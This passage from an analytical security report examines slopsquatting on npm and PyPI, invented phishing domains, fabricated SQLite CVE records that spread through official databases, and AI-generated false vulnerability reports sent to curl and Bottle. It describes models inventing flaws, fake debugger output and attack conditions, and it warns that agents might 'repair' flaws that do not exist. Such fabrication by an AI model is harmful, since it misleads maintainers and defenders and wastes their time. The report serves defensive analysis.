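Churilov calculates that a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raises the share of names registered from 1% to about 10.5%. The experiment can therefore rule out a rush to register the names, but not a moderate increase.

The test was also weaker than the number of names suggests. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads and Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository. PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on the original list, so publishing the others could not have led outsiders to register them.

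One of the 25 registered names was used for malware, which npm removed. Another was used for an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation, and the one published name was also used for an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so some may also be malicious. Half of the registrations of unpublished names came within 89 days.

It is also unclear whether models influenced these registrations. Programmers constantly publish packages with plausible names, and some will match a model's invention by chance. Churilov did not track a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented. If strangers registered 1% of those too, the invented names would be no more likely to be registered than other plausible names.

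The models also suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware the registries removed before the test. The 13 npm names are not strictly inventions, because npm had put a harmless placeholder under each. They still show that a model may keep recommending a name after a registry has found malware there. Attackers may have chosen these names for an older technique, such as typosquatting, rather than because of a model's output.

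### Invented web domains

A model can also invent the address of a company's login page or payment service. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) examines whether criminals register such addresses. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and other products that the article recommends as protection.

The team wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, using a program that first researched each brand's real products. The team then gave the prompts to two small models from 2025 at three levels of randomness and collected 2.1 million different URLs. The prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false assumption in a question. One asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which a member of the public would have no reason to visit. The results therefore show which addresses an attacker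 could get from a model, but not how often ordinary users would see them.

Unit 42 then checked the URLs automatically. For live sites, it consulted threat databases, ran the page and a screenshot through machine-learning classifiers, and compared the domain's owner with the brand's usual registration details. It put unregistered domains on a watch list. When somebody registered one, it repeated the checks and removed the domain if they showed it was harmless, for example because the brand had bought it.

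The threat databases marked 13,229 of the URLs (0.6%) as malicious. Two thirds of these were malware sites and about a sixth were phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. These URLs are dangerous to anyone who opens them, but they aren't necessarily all invented addresses that criminals had registered. A model may have seen a malicious address in its training text, or may have named a legitimate site that criminals had broken into.

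Another 809,455 URLs (37%) led to nothing. The share was 35% at the lowest level of randomness and 43% at the highest, so reducing a model's randomness lowers the share but does not eliminate it.

### How many of the domains an attacker could register

Unit 42 reports that the false URLs contained about 250,000 unregistered domains, but this does not fit its own breakdown. Half of the false URLs had an invented page on a real domain. Another 39.5% had an invented subdomain, such as "billing" in billing.example.com, which an attacker can't buy because only the owner of example.com can create it. Only 10.8% of the false URLs, or about 87,600, used a main domain that nobody had registered.

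Those URLs contain at most 87,600 different domains, and fewer if several URLs share a domain. The figure of 250,000 may include invented subdomains of registered domains, but the article doesn't explain the difference. Even the smaller number would give attackers many domains to choose from.

### Did the models predict the attacks?

The article's main evidence of real attacks is a set of six domains. The middle column gives the time from when the models first produced each domain to when somebody registered it.

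| Imitated organisation | Time until registration | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A phishing site that collected card, bank and identity details |
| A national postal service | 51 days | A copy of the brand's design that offered a malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days | A site that stole passwords from users in Bangladesh |
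| A second sports betting company | 40 days | A site by the same operator, registered within 18 minutes of the first |
| A regional European bank | 35 days | A new registration of a domain that had lapsed |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier | A site that stole company logins |

Unit 42 gives a range of 18 to 51 days for its successful predictions, though none of the six cases it describes has an 18-day gap. The dates are good evidence that models can produce a domain name before a criminal buys it, but not that the criminal got the name from a model.

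Several of these domains combine a brand's name with a word such as "login" or "business", as phishing domains have long done. The criminal who imitated the Emirati bank registered the domain on April 1, 2025, before one of the two tested models had come out. Unit 42 treats the later match as historical support for its theory. The match also shows that criminals can think of the same name without the tested models' answers.

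The marketplace case has a more direct link to AI. Files on the server showed that the criminal had used an AI coding assistant to build the phishing site. Unit 42 concludes that the criminal and Unit 42's own system reached the domain through the same tendencies of language models. But the evidence described doesn't show that the assistant chose the domain.

A long watch list can also match criminal registrations by chance. If criminals registered one in every 10,000 plausible brand domains for reasons unrelated to models, a list of 250,000 would produce about 25 apparent predictions. Unit 42 does not report how many domains on the list anyone registered, or how often criminals registered similar names that the models had not produced, and readers would need both figures to judge the method.

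It also does not show that anyone reached one of the six sites because a model recommended it. Phishing sites usually get visitors through messages or advertisements. A watch list could still help a company discover an imitation of its site early, whatever the criminal's reason for choosing the name. Unit 42 detected the marketplace domain on the day it was registered.

### PhantomRaven and the claim of real victims

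A confirmed case of harm would need three things: malware under a name that a model had invented, a download of that malware, and a victim who got the name from a model. Churilov's data include an npm name that a model invented before somebody registered it with malware, which meets the first condition. Lanyado and Eriksen recorded downloads, but their packages were harmless. The npm malware that Tom's Hardware linked to a company's llms.txt file is another possible case, but the reports don't establish that a model invented its name.

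The best-known claim of actual victims concerns PhantomRaven, a series of malicious npm packages that Koi Security reported in October 2025. Koi had found 126 packages, with more than 86,000 downloads in total since August. Each package contained only a program that printed "Hello, world!" but listed a second package at a web address the publisher controlled. npm fetched the second package during installation and ran its setup script. The script collected email addresses and details of the computer, and Koi reported that it also stole the access tokens programmers use to publish code.

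The number of downloads overstates the number of victims. If each of the 126 packages had one release, the usual 60 to 100 automatic downloads per release would account for about 7,600 to 12,600 of the total. Packages with several releases would have had more automatic downloads, and users may also have installed the same package repeatedly.

Koi calls the campaign slopsquatting. Koi's examples include the package unused-imports, whose name resembles that of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, confirms that the package was malicious. Koi suggests that a model might offer the shorter name, but reports no test in which a model did so.

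The name may have a simpler source. The setup example on npm's *eslint-plugin-unused-imports* page lists the genuine plugin in the configuration file as "unused-imports". A programmer who saw only that file could try to install the wrong package without consulting a model. A model could make the same mistake after reading thousands of such files, so we can't tell from the name alone whether an attacker had programmers or models in mind.

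Other researchers explain PhantomRaven's names differently. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) reported 83 more packages and said their names imitated brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. One package was version 99.0.0, a familiar sign of dependency confusion. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found another 88. They also use the term slopsquatting, but many of their examples are real names without a prefix, such as transform-typescript for @babel/plugin-transform-typescript. They describe some of these as bets that programmers would leave out the prefix, which is a human mistake.

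The purpose of the campaign is disputed. In March 2026, the person behind it told Misal and Raj that the packages were research, meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable and perhaps to earn rewards for reporting it. Misal and Raj found no sign that the code had taken actual passwords or tokens, and softened their wording. They still thought it was reasonable to call the code malware, because it collected far more than a test needed, gave users no notice and came from dozens of disposable accounts.

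Koi also wrote that it had found victims who installed the packages on a model's advice. Its evidence is that other packages listed PhantomRaven packages among their dependencies. These listings show that somebody included the packages, but not where that person got the names. Koi doesn't name any victims or reproduce any model's answer.

In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas is more cautious. She thinks slopsquatting is probably happening, but acknowledges that nobody can prove from the names what the attackers intended. Unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, which she says could come from AI recommendations, outdated instructions or other packages' dependencies. npm's page for the genuine plugin lists 4.2 million weekly downloads, about 18,000 times as many.

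### The August 2026 campaign

In August 2026, somebody published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within a few days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes code that gave an attacker remote access to Windows, Mac and Linux computers. The code ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's article reports no test of whether models suggest the names, and it leaves open whether they are model inventions or randomly generated variations. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a more ordinary explanation, that the attacker apparently used a program to combine terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. This produced names like dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery, which a model seems unlikely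 to recommend to many people.

Researchers could check this by giving several models ordinary programming questions on the subjects the packages claim to cover and counting how often the malicious names appear. The models would need to have been trained before the campaign and have no web access, because otherwise they could repeat names from reports about the malware.

None of these accounts identifies a person or company that installed a malicious package because a model had invented its name. This is only weak evidence that no such victim exists, because a programmer may delete the conversation in which the name appeared, and a company that discovers stolen credentials may never learn which package was responsible. Agents could make such cases easier to prove, since a complete log of an agent's session would contain both the name the model wrote and the command that installed the package.

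## False vulnerability records in the official databases

False records have real CVE IDs but describe flaws that don't exist, so checking that the ID is real doesn't catch them. In late July 2026, a batch of these records appeared for SQLite, a database engine used in phones, web browsers and much other software.

Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, investigated the batch for the security company JFrog. A new GitHub account called programmervuln had published 55 advisories, and JFrog judged 54 of them to be fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified. Many of the advisories concerned SQLite. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that the rest concerned a library for camera images and an audio library for small devices. Coopersmith also noted that only some of the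 advisories had appeared on cve.org, so there were probably fewer official records than advisories.

JFrog published detailed checks of six SQLite records. All six claimed a "use-after-free", an error in which a program releases memory and then keeps using it. Attackers can sometimes exploit this to crash a program or take control of it. The researchers compared each claim with SQLite's source code, compiled the official releases, and ran the test commands from each advisory with a memory-error detector turned on.

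| Record | Score | What was wrong with the claim | What the test commands did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | It blamed a function that version 3.41 did not contain | Ran without a crash |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | It credited a fix to version 3.51.3, which left the relevant file unchanged | Failed as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The "faulty" lines were a comment and a request for memory | Ran without a memory error |
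| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | It blamed a function that version 3.41 did not contain | Failed before reaching the code in question |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | It cited lines past the end of the file | Failed before reaching the code in question |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | It gave a real function the wrong number of arguments | Ran normally |

### A missing function and missing lines

CVE-2026-51302 describes a bug in SQLite 3.41 that involves a function missing from that version. According to the record, SQLite releases memory in sqlite3ReleaseTempReg and then uses it in exprComputeOperands, which SQLite's developers did not add until the middle of 2025, well after version 3.41.

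JFrog's other finding makes it unlikely that the flaw was real and the advisory just gave the wrong version. SQLite keeps temporary values in numbered slots, and sqlite3ReleaseTempReg only marks a slot's number as available for reuse. It doesn't free any memory, so there is no freed memory for later code to use.

CVE-2026-51296 reported a flaw in a function called jsonRemoveFunc, which supposedly released an object at line 3555 and then used it at line 3575. The file has only 2,706 lines in version 3.41.0. JFrog found the real function about 2,000 lines earlier and saw no memory error in it.

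Petr Khartskhaev, who handled the report for the Linux distribution Fedora, had rejected this record two days before JFrog published. His analysis is in a ticket opened by Nair (2026), *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*. Khartskhaev found that the line numbers matched the newest branch of SQLite, 3.53.4, so he examined that code too. The function there returns immediately after each release of memory, so it never uses the freed memory. He couldn't reproduce the crash, and he noticed that another record, CVE-2026-51298, cited the same lines. He closed the ticket as "not a bug" about four and a half hours after Nair opened it.

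Whoever wrote the records seems to have taken names and line numbers from recent source code and attached an old version number. This made the records harder to dismiss at a glance. The link in CVE-2026-51302 led to SQLite's current code rather than to version 3.41, so a reader who followed it could probably have found the function.

### From a public form to an official record

The records started with MITRE's public form for requesting CVE IDs. According to Berger, the form has no real identity check and lets submitters propose a severity score. The CVE Program requires a public reference, but a page on the submitter's own GitHub account was enough.

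MITRE had time to ask SQLite's developers about CVE-2026-51304 before publishing it. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026), a copy of the official data kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, shows that MITRE reserved the number on June 7 and published the record 50 days later, on July 27. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) writes that MITRE never contacted the developers. Richard Hipp created SQLite, so his team could have checked the claims quickly.

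Coopersmith explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software rely on an "honor system". They trust the requester to have verified the report because they often lack the money or the software access to check it themselves. SQLite's source code is public, so lack of access does not explain this case. A participant in Hipp's forum discussion argued that the CVE Program's rules still made MITRE responsible for the accuracy of these records and for contacting the supplier.

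Other databases copied CVE-2026-51302 within minutes. MITRE's own data give midnight as the publication time, which is probably a placeholder. Gooding (2026) reported in November, in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, that an old system caused such errors. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), an automatic log kept by the Dutch national cyber security centre, gives a better timeline. The centre's system picked up the record at 15:41 UTC on July 27 and gave it a priority score two seconds later. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026) shows that the company, a major Linux supplier, imported the record into its ticket system at 16:01. The NVD published it at 16:17.

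### What CISA and NIST added

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds information to CVE records that other organisations have published. By July 28 it had classified the flaw as a use-after-free and scored it 9.8. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) also contains three labels of the kind CISA uses to rank urgency. They indicated that a proof of concept existed, that attackers could automate the attack and that a successful attack would give them total control. The GitHub page contained test commands, but they did nothing harmful when JFrog ran them. CISA had apparently recorded that the commands existed without running them.

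The records' critical rating probably came from a single assessment, although Berger writes that the NVD flagged them as critical and that CISA agreed. The NVD displays scores from other organisations beside its own, and NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) credits the weakness type to CISA. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-51296 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), which reproduces the NVD's data for the JSON record, shows a secondary score with CISA's source number. Someone who saw the same score from both agencies could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

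NIST made the claims machine-readable. NVD's *CVE-2026-51304 Detail* (2026) shows that by July 29 the record had a list of affected software in the standard format that scanners read. To produce this list, NIST translates the product and version named in a record into standard codes, but doesn't test whether that version has the flaw. The NVD had also labelled one of the links "Third Party Advisory", though the third party was presumably the account that had made the false claim.

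### Four scores for one nonexistent flaw

The flaw described in CVE-2026-51302 did not exist, but CISA scored it 9.8. Red Hat first scored it 10.0, the maximum, and had lowered this to 7.6 by the time JFrog published on July 30. The open-source vulnerability database OSV gave it 7.5.

CVSS scores depend on answers to a fixed set of questions about an attack. CISA's answers were that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, exploit it easily, and do so without an account or any action by a user. Each answer has a number:

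exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

CISA also assumed that the attack would completely compromise the secrecy, integrity and availability of the data. Each of these has the value 0.56, which gives:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The two parts add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. Red Hat differed only in judging that the damage could spread beyond SQLite, which raised the score to 10.0. OSV scored it 7.5, assuming that the attack is difficult and requires an account.

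All these scores measure how severe the flaw would be if the advisory were true. CVSS 3.1 has an optional setting for the credibility of a report, but the base score that databases usually display leaves it out. Red Hat therefore rated the same nonexistent attack as less severe when it lowered the score from 10.0 to 7.6.

### Into national advisories and scanners

According to NCSC-NL's log, the record was linked to 21 entries for Red Hat products and components by the early hours of July 29. About eight hours later, NCSC-NL issued an advisory with the 10.0 score and announced that SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw and released updates. The CVE description mentioned no fix, so this false statement was new and possibly came from a standard advisory template.

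INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also republished the description in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). Invicti, a company that sells web scanners, listed the record in its vulnerability database as *Sqlite Use After Free Vulnerability* and rated it "Critical".

Many scanners can't detect a false record because they don't try the attack. For a genuine SQLite flaw, Tenable's *SQLite <= 3.51.1 Information Disclosure* (2026) states that its scanner Nessus relied only on the version number reported by the software. A scanner that treated CVE-2026-51302 the same way would falsely flag every computer with SQLite 3.41.0, even though the version number was correct.

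### Why the checks are thin

NIST has been short of capacity since early 2024. It warned of temporary delays that February, and The Record (2024) reported that NIST had analysed only 199 of the 3,370 vulnerabilities submitted in one month. In May, NIST (2024) announced that it had hired a contractor and expected to return to its earlier pace within a few months. But the backlog was more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days*.

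In its April 2026 announcement, NIST acknowledged that it had been unable to clear the backlog, despite processing nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. It moved unprocessed records that the NVD had published before March 1 to a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA that submitted the record had already supplied one, so the CNA's score is now more often the only one.

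The number of records then grew even faster. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

VulnCheck's count works out at about 316 records a day, while NIST's record output in 2025 was about 115 a day. If testing a claim took two hours on average, testing 316 a day would require 79 people working eight hours a day, including weekends. Complicated flaws and commercial software would take much longer. Berger told The Next Web that convincing fakes now take almost no effort to produce but are as much work to check as ever.

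The backlog can't fully explain the SQLite case because NIST did process some of these records. AKAOMA's copy shows that the NVD had marked CVE-2026-51296 as "Analyzed" by July 29, two days after publication. Berger describes the NVD before 2024 as a reliable safety net whose experts validated submissions. NIST describes the work more narrowly, as adding details such as severity scores and product lists. False records also existed before the current wave of AI-written ones. According to *Got a bogus CVE?*, a public list on GitHub, anyone can request a CVE number without contacting the software's maintainers, and validation is cursory. More staff doing the same work would clear the backlog but might still approve a well-written false record.

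Some checks would have taken little effort. The JSON record cited line 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines, an error anyone could have found by opening the right version of the file. A program could compare cited line numbers with file lengths if submissions gave file names and versions in a standard form.

*False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System*, by the security firm Truesec, also blames job cuts at CISA. Staff shortages may have contributed, but Truesec gives no evidence that CISA would have run the test commands without the cuts.

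### Withdrawal and the copies that remained

On July 29, Hipp began receiving emails from security analysts about the false records. The Linux supplier SUSE told him that it had run many of the records through Anthropic's model Claude, which classified them as "fabricated". JFrog reported its findings to GitHub's advisory database, Red Hat and the NVD. On July 31, MITRE rejected the records and replaced each description with an instruction not to use the record. CVE-2026-51302 had been public for just under four days.

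Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, attributes the withdrawal to the persistence of SQLite's creator, Hipp. Hipp attributes it to pressure from other people and complains that MITRE ignores his team. Coopersmith wrote that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch. If so, it may also have withdrawn a record for the one bug that JFrog considered real.

The day after the original record was rejected, OSV's copy, *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), still had the full description and a 7.5 score, with no sign of the withdrawal. OSV generates such entries automatically from the CVE list. This one also had a second identifier, BIT-sqlite-2026-51302, so a search for the CVE ID alone could miss copies filed under that name.

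SUSE's public data changed more slowly than its analysts' opinion. CIRCL's copy shows that SUSE first published a file on CVE-2026-51304 on July 30, the day after Hipp reported the result of SUSE's check with Claude. On August 1, the file still rated the flaw "important". This record may not have been among those SUSE checked, but the delay shows how a company can reach a correct judgement without that judgement reaching its customers' software.

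Withdrawn records can also retain false data in the fields that programs read. NCSC-NL withdrew its advisory on August 3 by crossing out the text and adding a correction, but the data fields still contained a score of 10.0 and listed SQLite as "known affected". A program that read only those fields would have missed the correction. OpenCVE likewise displayed "10.0 Critical" beside the instruction not to use the record.

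Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* (2026) correctly marks another SQLite record as rejected but still repeats the record's invented history, in which the developers fixed the flaw in SQLite 3.41.1, released on May 2, 2026. According to Voss, the much newer version 3.53.0 came out on April 9, about three weeks before the supposed fix.

### Evidence of falsity and evidence of AI

There is strong evidence that the six records JFrog tested are false. Anyone can check it by downloading the same versions of SQLite, counting the lines and running the commands. Khartskhaev independently reached the same conclusion about one of the records, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* later reported that the company's own analysis had found its products unaffected. The code comparisons make the case convincing. A failed test command alone would not prove that no flaw exists, because a genuine bug can come with a faulty demonstration.

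The figure of 54 out of 55 has less support. Berger attributes it to a "broader audit" but doesn't explain how JFrog checked the other advisories. MITRE's decision to reject the batch is consistent with the figure but doesn't confirm each case.

The evidence that a model wrote the advisories is much weaker. JFrog ran them through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, and it flagged all of them. Security advisories are short and formulaic, which could mislead such a program, and Berger does not report how GPTZero rated genuine ones. The original description of CVE-2026-51302 contains the phrase "has a use-after-free vulnerability exists in", a mistake that a current model is unlikely to make on its own, so a person may have edited or translated the text.

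The invented fix and the detailed but irrelevant line numbers resemble other model errors, but a careless or dishonest person could also have produced them. The account holder's identity and motive remain unknown. NCSC-NL wrote that a language model had "very probably" hallucinated the flaw, then dropped the qualification in its revision history. Its source was Hipp's forum discussion, so its assessment isn't independent evidence of AI authorship.

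### Similar cases

In October 2025, developers on the oss-security mailing list discussed questionable CVEs for dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to manage network addresses. According to the disclosure, the supplier had not responded. Stanley (2025) replied in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* that he now ignored or quickly closed dubious reports to his own projects because so many people submitted unchecked model output. A supplier's silence is therefore poor evidence that a flaw is real, since the supplier may have thought the report wasn't worth answering.

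Models have also attached wrong CVE IDs to security news. In *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, Jericho collected examples from automated Twitter accounts. One account announced a serious flaw in the Apache web server under a bogus CVE ID, and another gave both the wrong ID and the wrong manufacturer. MITRE had not published these claims, so they are cases of wrong or invented identifiers rather than false records. Jericho is openly hostile to AI and gives no error rate, but the examples show such mistakes reaching the public through services that sell or publish threat intelligence.

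### Effects on decisions

The false SQLite records changed severity scores and official advice, and they also took up staff time. Red Hat's main ticket for CVE-2026-51296 depended on eight others, including the Fedora ticket that Khartskhaev investigated (Red Hat, 2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51303 sqlite* (2026) shows five more tickets for another record. The number of tickets doesn't measure the hours spent on them, and staff may have closed some with little work.

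Companies that repair the highest-scoring flaws first may have lost more time, but no figures are available. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to consider evidence of exploitation and their own exposure as well as severity, which would probably have made this case less urgent. CIRCL's page lists only a 0.34% chance that attackers would exploit CVE-2026-51304 in the next 30 days, as estimated by the prediction system EPSS. EPSS did not identify the record as false, but a team using it would have had less reason to interrupt other work.

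Hipp advised that people could probably assume new CVEs against SQLite were fake, which was reasonable during that week, but ignoring all new SQLite reports would be a mistake. Voss reports that SQLite's developers had fixed many genuine bugs found with AI since April, and that version 3.53.4 consisted mostly of such fixes. False records are harmful partly because they arrive among real ones that look similar.

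Berger and The Next Web both warn that an AI agent might damage working code by trying to repair a flaw that does not exist, though neither describes this happening in the SQLite case. Most companies would usually respond to such a record by installing a newer version of SQLite, which would waste some time but leave the program's own code unchanged. The danger is greater when an agent has permission to edit the source code.

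Earlier experiments make the prediction plausible. ChatGPT wrote believable advisories for 97 of 100 fake CVE IDs, and the models that Dasu and colleagues tested usually accepted fictional packages. SUSE's experience is evidence against it, because Claude recognised many of the false records. The task may explain the difference, since SUSE was checking whether the claims were valid, whereas an instruction to fix a flaw presupposes that the flaw exists. A direct test would be to give agents real and false records for the same program, ask them to repair each flaw, and count how often they changed correct code.

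## Invented findings sent to software maintainers and incident responders

SQLite's developers learned of the false records about their software only after MITRE had published them. Other invented findings go straight to a project's maintainers, who have to work out whether the flaw is real. The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

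### The reports of 2025

In May 2025, somebody reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for fetching web pages. According to *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) account of a talk by Stenberg, the report included demonstration code, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

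Maintainers normally ask for debugger output as proof, so fake output makes the report look as if somebody has already tested the claim. Searching curl's source code for the function's name would have exposed the report faster than studying the evidence.

Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl were genuine vulnerabilities. By early July 2025, the share for that year was about 5%, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). He classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop". Removing those would have raised the genuine share only to about 6% (5/80), so recognisable machine-written reports can't account for most of the decline. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid it better, but his figures can't confirm this.

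Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team, for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If h is the number of hours per report and v is the share that are genuine, the time spent on other reports for every genuine flaw is:

h × (1 − v) / v

At 15%, this comes to between 8.5 and 68 hours, and at 5%, between 28.5 and 228 hours. The upper figures are probably too high, because the team can dismiss an obvious fake faster than it can study a real flaw. But some of Stenberg's colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use up all that time.

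### The end of the bug bounty

Since April 2019, curl had run a bug bounty, a program that pays people who report security flaws. It offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thought the money explained why so many reporters called their findings critical.

Stenberg tried milder measures first. Willison (2025) reproduces his May 6, 2025 announcement that reporters would have to state whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg added that he had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. Brockmeier recounts that asking about AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Anyone curl banned could open a new account the next day, though public ridicule helped a little.

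The curl bug bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the aim was to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". He decided against charging people to submit reports, partly because this would also deter some who had found real flaws. On February 4 he wrote that, based on early data, ending the payments might not make much difference.

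### How the reports changed in 2026

The invented reports then largely stopped. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, the platform that had handled its bounty, and in late April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
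| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Almost every report now showed signs of AI, but most were of high quality. Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless reporters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Better models and more skilled use of them are the more likely cause.

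The improvement did not reduce the team's work. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in late May that he was receiving more than one report a day. At one a day and a 15% success rate, the team would confirm about one vulnerability a week and examine six other reports, about three times as many as in early 2025. Many of the unconfirmed reports describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, but the team still has to work out which.

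The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In later posts, he announced that from October 26 reporters should submit low- or medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders could share the work. He had considered ignoring the minor ones, but under the CVE Program's appeals process, another organisation could assign a CVE number to a genuine flaw that curl had refused to recognise.

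### One project among many

This evidence doesn't show how common invented reports are elsewhere, and curl's 2025 figures probably overstate the problem for other projects. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties and found that curl's volume of reports had risen sharply over the year to January 2026, while Ruby, Node and Rails had seen little change or a slight decline. Stenberg could not explain why curl fared worse.

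The evidence from other projects is mostly anecdotal. After Stenberg's talk, one listener told him that reports to a project without a bounty had risen by 600%, but Brockmeier does not name the project or say what share of the reports were false. Stenberg called his 2026 survey of other maintainers unscientific because it covered only people who happened to see his question and chose to answer. A reliable rate would require a sample of projects that recorded every report, how they classified it and how long that took. The projects would also need a common definition of a vulnerability, and even curl changed its own during 2026 by raising its threshold for the lowest severity level.

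### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Today's errors are harder to spot because the code and the behaviour are usually real. In May 2026, the curl project received an analysis listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. It was produced by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings and confirmed one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The analysis also described about 20 bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and almost all of those descriptions were correct.

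A larger batch arrived on November 5 from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source code. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg reports the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing. The one that was completely wrong had the safe and unsafe methods the wrong way round, so its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A maintainer noticed the error, but an agent with permission to apply such repairs might have missed it.

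### An attack that begins after the break-in

A report can also describe real code accurately but invent the conditions that would make the code dangerous. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), by the developer of the Python web framework Bottle, gives an example involving cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser.

The application in the example signs each cookie with a secret key and checks the signature when the cookie comes back, so that visitors can't alter it. The application then decodes the cookie's contents with Python's pickle format. Pickled data can contain instructions that run during decoding, which makes it unsafe to accept from strangers. According to the report, an attacker who had obtained the key could sign a malicious cookie and run code on the server.

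The report's claim is true, but it did not explain how the attacker would get the key. A website normally keeps the key on its server, so someone who has it may already have broken in. Looking up the function or running the demonstration does not expose this problem, because the function exists and a test that starts with the key will always succeed. A reader has to ask whether an attacker could get the key in the first place.

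Keys do sometimes leak without a break-in, for example when a programmer publishes one by mistake. Pickle then makes the damage worse, because the attacker can run code, not just forge cookies. Bottle's developer accepts that a bug deserves a fix if it greatly increases the harm from another common mistake, but thinks it usually needs only a public bug report, not a CVE ID. The developer says models invent such conditions most often when told to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. Stenberg describes a similar pattern at curl, where models combine options in sequences that no real application is likely to use.

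### What rejecting AI reports would cost

Rejecting all model-written reports might have been a reasonable response to the HTTP/3 report in 2025, but it would have kept out real flaws a year later. By October 2026, Stenberg had written that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. One report from around then revealed a flaw that curl rated "high", a level it had given to only two others since 2021. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years.

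According to Stenberg, AI tools that the project chose to use had also led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year by May, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Attackers can use the same tools, so they may find a flaw even if maintainers refuse to hear about it.

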